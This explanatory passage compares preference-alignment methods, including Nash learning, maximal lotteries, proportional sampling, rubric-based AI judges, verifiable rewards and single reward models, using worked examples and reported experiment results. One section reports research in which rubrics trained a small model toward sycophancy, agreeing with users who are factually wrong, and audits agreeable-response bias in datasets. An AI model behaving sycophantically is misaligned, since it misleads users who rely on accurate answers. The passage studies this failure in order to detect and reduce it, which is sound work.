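Nash learning from human feedback doesn't score responses individually. In the first of the two steps described in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026), developers fit a network that reads two responses together and predicts how likely people are to prefer one to the other. Because the network doesn't have to give each response a score, it can represent preference cycles.

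They then set up a game between two players. Each player assigns a probability to every response and draws one at random, and the payoff depends on which of the two responses people prefer. The policy is the best strategy against the strongest possible opponent:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of: average of P(y ≻ y′), with y drawn from π and y′ from π′

Nash learning adds a KL penalty for both players. Without the penalty, the solution is a voting rule called a maximal lottery, which Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend for language models.

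In the colour example, two people rank the colours red, green, blue and three rank them blue, red, green. The table gives the first player's payoff, which is the number of votes for that player's colour minus the number for the opponent's.

| First player's colour | Against red | Against green | Against blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | +5 | −1 |
| Green | −5 | 0 | −1 |
| Blue | +1 | +1 | 0 |

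Blue beats red and green by one vote each, so a player who picks either of them a fifth of the time loses an average of 0.2 votes to an opponent who always picks blue. The only safe strategy is therefore to always pick blue. Red's 5–0 win over green put red ahead under the Borda rule, but it doesn't matter here because a good opponent never picks green.

If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one, then every response loses to one of the others. The maximal lottery picks each with probability one third, and any opponent then wins as often as it loses. If the majorities differ in size, the lottery picks each response with a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. For example, if A beats B by 55 to 45, B beats C by 60 to 40 and C beats A by 65 to 35, the lottery picks A a third of the time, B half of the time and C a sixth of the time.

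Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested both cases by training Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, on 2,048 simulated comparisons. In the colour example, ordinary RLHF chose red almost every time, while a method based on the game almost always chose blue. With cyclic preferences, the game-based method chose each colour about a third of the time, whereas RLHF settled on one colour, which happened to be green.

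A KL penalty makes these results less extreme. If the payoff is the chance of winning, β is 0.1 and the starting probabilities are equal, the equilibrium gives blue 64% of the weight, red 31% and green 5%. If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, Nash learning has no advantage over RLHF. Koriyama and Liang show that when the fitted utility is a difference between two scores, Nash learning gives the same policy as RLHF with those scores.

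### What the game leaves unsolved

Nash learning still fits one pairwise model to everybody's labels, so errors in those labels affect its results. With enough data, errors that flip every label with the same probability leave the maximal lottery unchanged. But errors in one direction can still reverse a 60–40 majority for blue over red, and the lottery then puts all its weight on red.

The same all-or-nothing behaviour affects minorities. When people split 51–49 between two responses, the lottery gives the majority's response every time. The lottery keeps an irrelevant third option from overturning the majority's preference, and Nash learning has the best guarantee on average utility, but neither property helps the 49%.

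The game has no information about time either. Maura-Rivero and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is static and could become outdated, and they suggest a version that keeps adding new preference data. They also note that the approach depends on a good estimate of how people compare responses, which noise and drift degrade.

### Giving each view its share

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, want the policy to give each response about as often as people rank it first. Pairwise data don't reveal those shares, but they do limit them. People who rank a response first prefer it to every alternative, so their share can't exceed the response's lowest win rate, u. The method gives each response a probability in proportion to u:

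probability of response y = u(y) / (sum of u over all responses)

In the colour example, red's lowest win rate is 40%, green's is 0% and blue's is 60%. The policy therefore answers "red" 40% of the time and "blue" 60% of the time, which matches people's first choices.

The match isn't always so good. Suppose half of the population ranks A first, B second and C last, and the other half ranks them in the reverse order. Every comparison splits evenly, so the method gives each response a third of the weight, although nobody ranks B first. A population with completely random rankings would produce the same comparisons. A third would be the right weight there, because a third of people would rank each response first. No method that uses only anonymous comparisons can tell these two populations apart.

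The researchers tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. To measure proportionality, they divided each film's probability under the policy by its share of first choices and took the lowest ratio.

| Method | Win rate against a random film | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 77.8% | 0 |
| Nash learning | 77.1% | 0 |
| Proportional method | 59.9% | 0.49 |

A tuning parameter moves the method gradually from proportionality towards majority rule. At the majority-rule extreme, it matched RLHF's win rate, but its proportionality fell to zero. The results with a language model were weaker. When GPT-4.1 played annotators who wanted different levels of expertise, proportionality was 0.14 with the new method and 0.13 with DPO. For annotators who wanted different styles, it was 0.50 with the new method and 0.38 with DPO. Kim and colleagues describe these results as initial evidence,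 and say the method uses about as much computation as RLHF, which is more than DPO uses.

Proportional sampling can also give users the answer they prefer less often on average. In the wine-stain example, the policy would give the short answer 70% of the time, regardless of who asks. Users would get their preferred answer 58% of the time on average, compared with 70% if everyone got the short one. The minority would do better, but would still get the long answer only 30% of the time. Chua and colleagues raise a related worry that methods designed for diversity can still reduce several acceptable answers to one target. Proportional sampling avoids this for answers that some people rank first, but it doesn't account for how people feel about their second choice.

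Label errors change the policy more gradually here than in a maximal lottery. If two responses split 51–49 and errors shift the split to 49–51, the policy changes by two percentage points instead of reversing. But the policy also reproduces slips and out-of-date labels in proportion to their share of the data.

### Written principles, rubrics and AI judges

Developers can also write down what they want and have a language model judge responses against it. They may write general principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI of 2022, or a rubric for a particular task. This method needs few or no human comparisons, so careless choices by annotators matter much less. However, training then depends on the written standard and the judge's interpretation of it, as it previously depended on the fitted reward model.

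Small choices in the wording can affect the policy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that were likely to lead judges to favour sycophantic answers, and had Claude Opus write rubrics for them. The instructions for writing the rubrics didn't mention agreement, yet the rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

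The team then trained Llama 3.2 3B for 1,000 steps against each rubric and, for comparison, against a second rubric that favoured the opposite of the same value. Models trained with the first kind of rubric agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the opposite kind and 37.9% for a neutral judge. The gap between the paired rubrics grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps to 3.0 by the end. All 20 pairs differed in the same direction, but another 20 values, chosen at random, had effects in both directions. The experiment shows that a well-meant rubric can train a fault into a model, but the effect was small even for values selected to produce it.

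Anyone can read a rubric, so a developer who finds the line about avoiding corrections can delete it, whereas the same preference in a fitted reward model is spread over billions of parameters. Changing the text also takes less time than collecting new comparisons. But when public opinion changes, the judge keeps applying the old rubric until somebody notices and rewrites it. A single rubric also imposes one answer on everyone where people disagree, although the people who write it can at least see that they are making that decision.

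*PrivacyAlign* combines a judge with human labels. For each training prompt, the judge is given two to six people's comments on a pair of reference responses and uses those comments to compare the policy's new responses. The judge has access to the individual annotations, but the method still reduces them to a single ranking. Each response's reward is its average margin over the other responses in its group, which has the same form as a Borda score.

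### When a program can check the answer

Verifiable rewards need no human labels because a program checks the answer. This removes annotators' mistakes and differences of taste, provided the test is correct and covers everything the developer cares about.

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, credit this kind of training with the greatest advances in reasoning and tool use. They also list tasks that have no such check, including open-ended research, trip planning and creative writing. A program can confirm that a holiday plan stays within the budget, but not that the traveller will enjoy it. Emotional support, tone and most advice are similarly hard to check, and people tend to disagree about them.

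For such tasks, more comparisons may not be enough, even if they contain no errors and everyone agrees on them. Zhao and colleagues consider a model that has several strategies and can't tell in advance which one suits a question. The table gives numbers that fit one of their examples.

| Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
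| Careful checking | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Unusual approach | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Careful checking has the highest total value, but the direct answer beats both alternatives by two comparisons to one. RLHF and Nash learning therefore both train the model to answer directly. The comparison on the first question records that the direct answer was better, but not that it was better by only 0.1.

Zhao and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies, whatever algorithm the developer uses. They conclude that such tasks need human scores on a meaningful scale, along with new algorithms. Scores would record the difference between 0.1 and 0.9, but people often struggle to score consistently.

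### The case for keeping one reward model

The alternatives have their own drawbacks, and a single reward model has some practical advantages. The developer needs less compute and storage to train and keep one model, and every label contributes to it.

A single reward model is also easier to audit. Its developer can test it on the same prompts before each release and report its accuracy for each group of annotators. Critics can examine the same model, and one organisation is responsible for it. If a million users each had a personal reward model, nobody could inspect them all, and two users might get different answers to the same factual question without knowing it. This argument is strongest for facts and safety rules, which shouldn't vary between users, and weakest for length and tone, which users could choose for themselves without harm.

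In Meta's study of existing preference data, Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, and it was often largest where the user was right. But when users made false claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. A developer who pools datasets can use this kind of audit to find the parts that reward unwarranted agreement and give them less weight before training.

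A single reward model can also keep up with change if developers update it. Meta's chatbot team restored accuracy on each new batch of conversations by retraining on recent comparisons, and iterated RLHF reduced overoptimisation in simulations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style survey, recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to catch changes in how annotators label. These checks work with one shared model and an ordinary labelling team, but they don't help a minority whose preferences are outnumbered in the pooled labels.

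| Approach | Tolerates wrong labels? | Represents people who disagree? | Notices change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward distributions | Partly, but mixes slips with taste | Yes, until someone averages the scores | No |
| Personalised or clustered rewards | Poorly with few labels per user | Yes, with enough data from each user or group | Only with continuing feedback |
| Nash learning and maximal lotteries | Uniform flips, but not one-sided errors | Follows majorities and handles cycles | No |
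| Population-proportional methods | Errors shift the policy gradually | Roughly, but users get answers by chance | No |
| Principles, rubrics and AI judges | Avoid annotators' slips, but not the judge's errors | Only if the text allows for it | No, but the text is easy to edit |
| Verifiable rewards | Yes, if the check is right | Don't apply to matters of taste | Only if someone updates the check |
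| One refreshed reward model | Random slips, but not shared bias | No | Yes, if fresh labels reflect current users |
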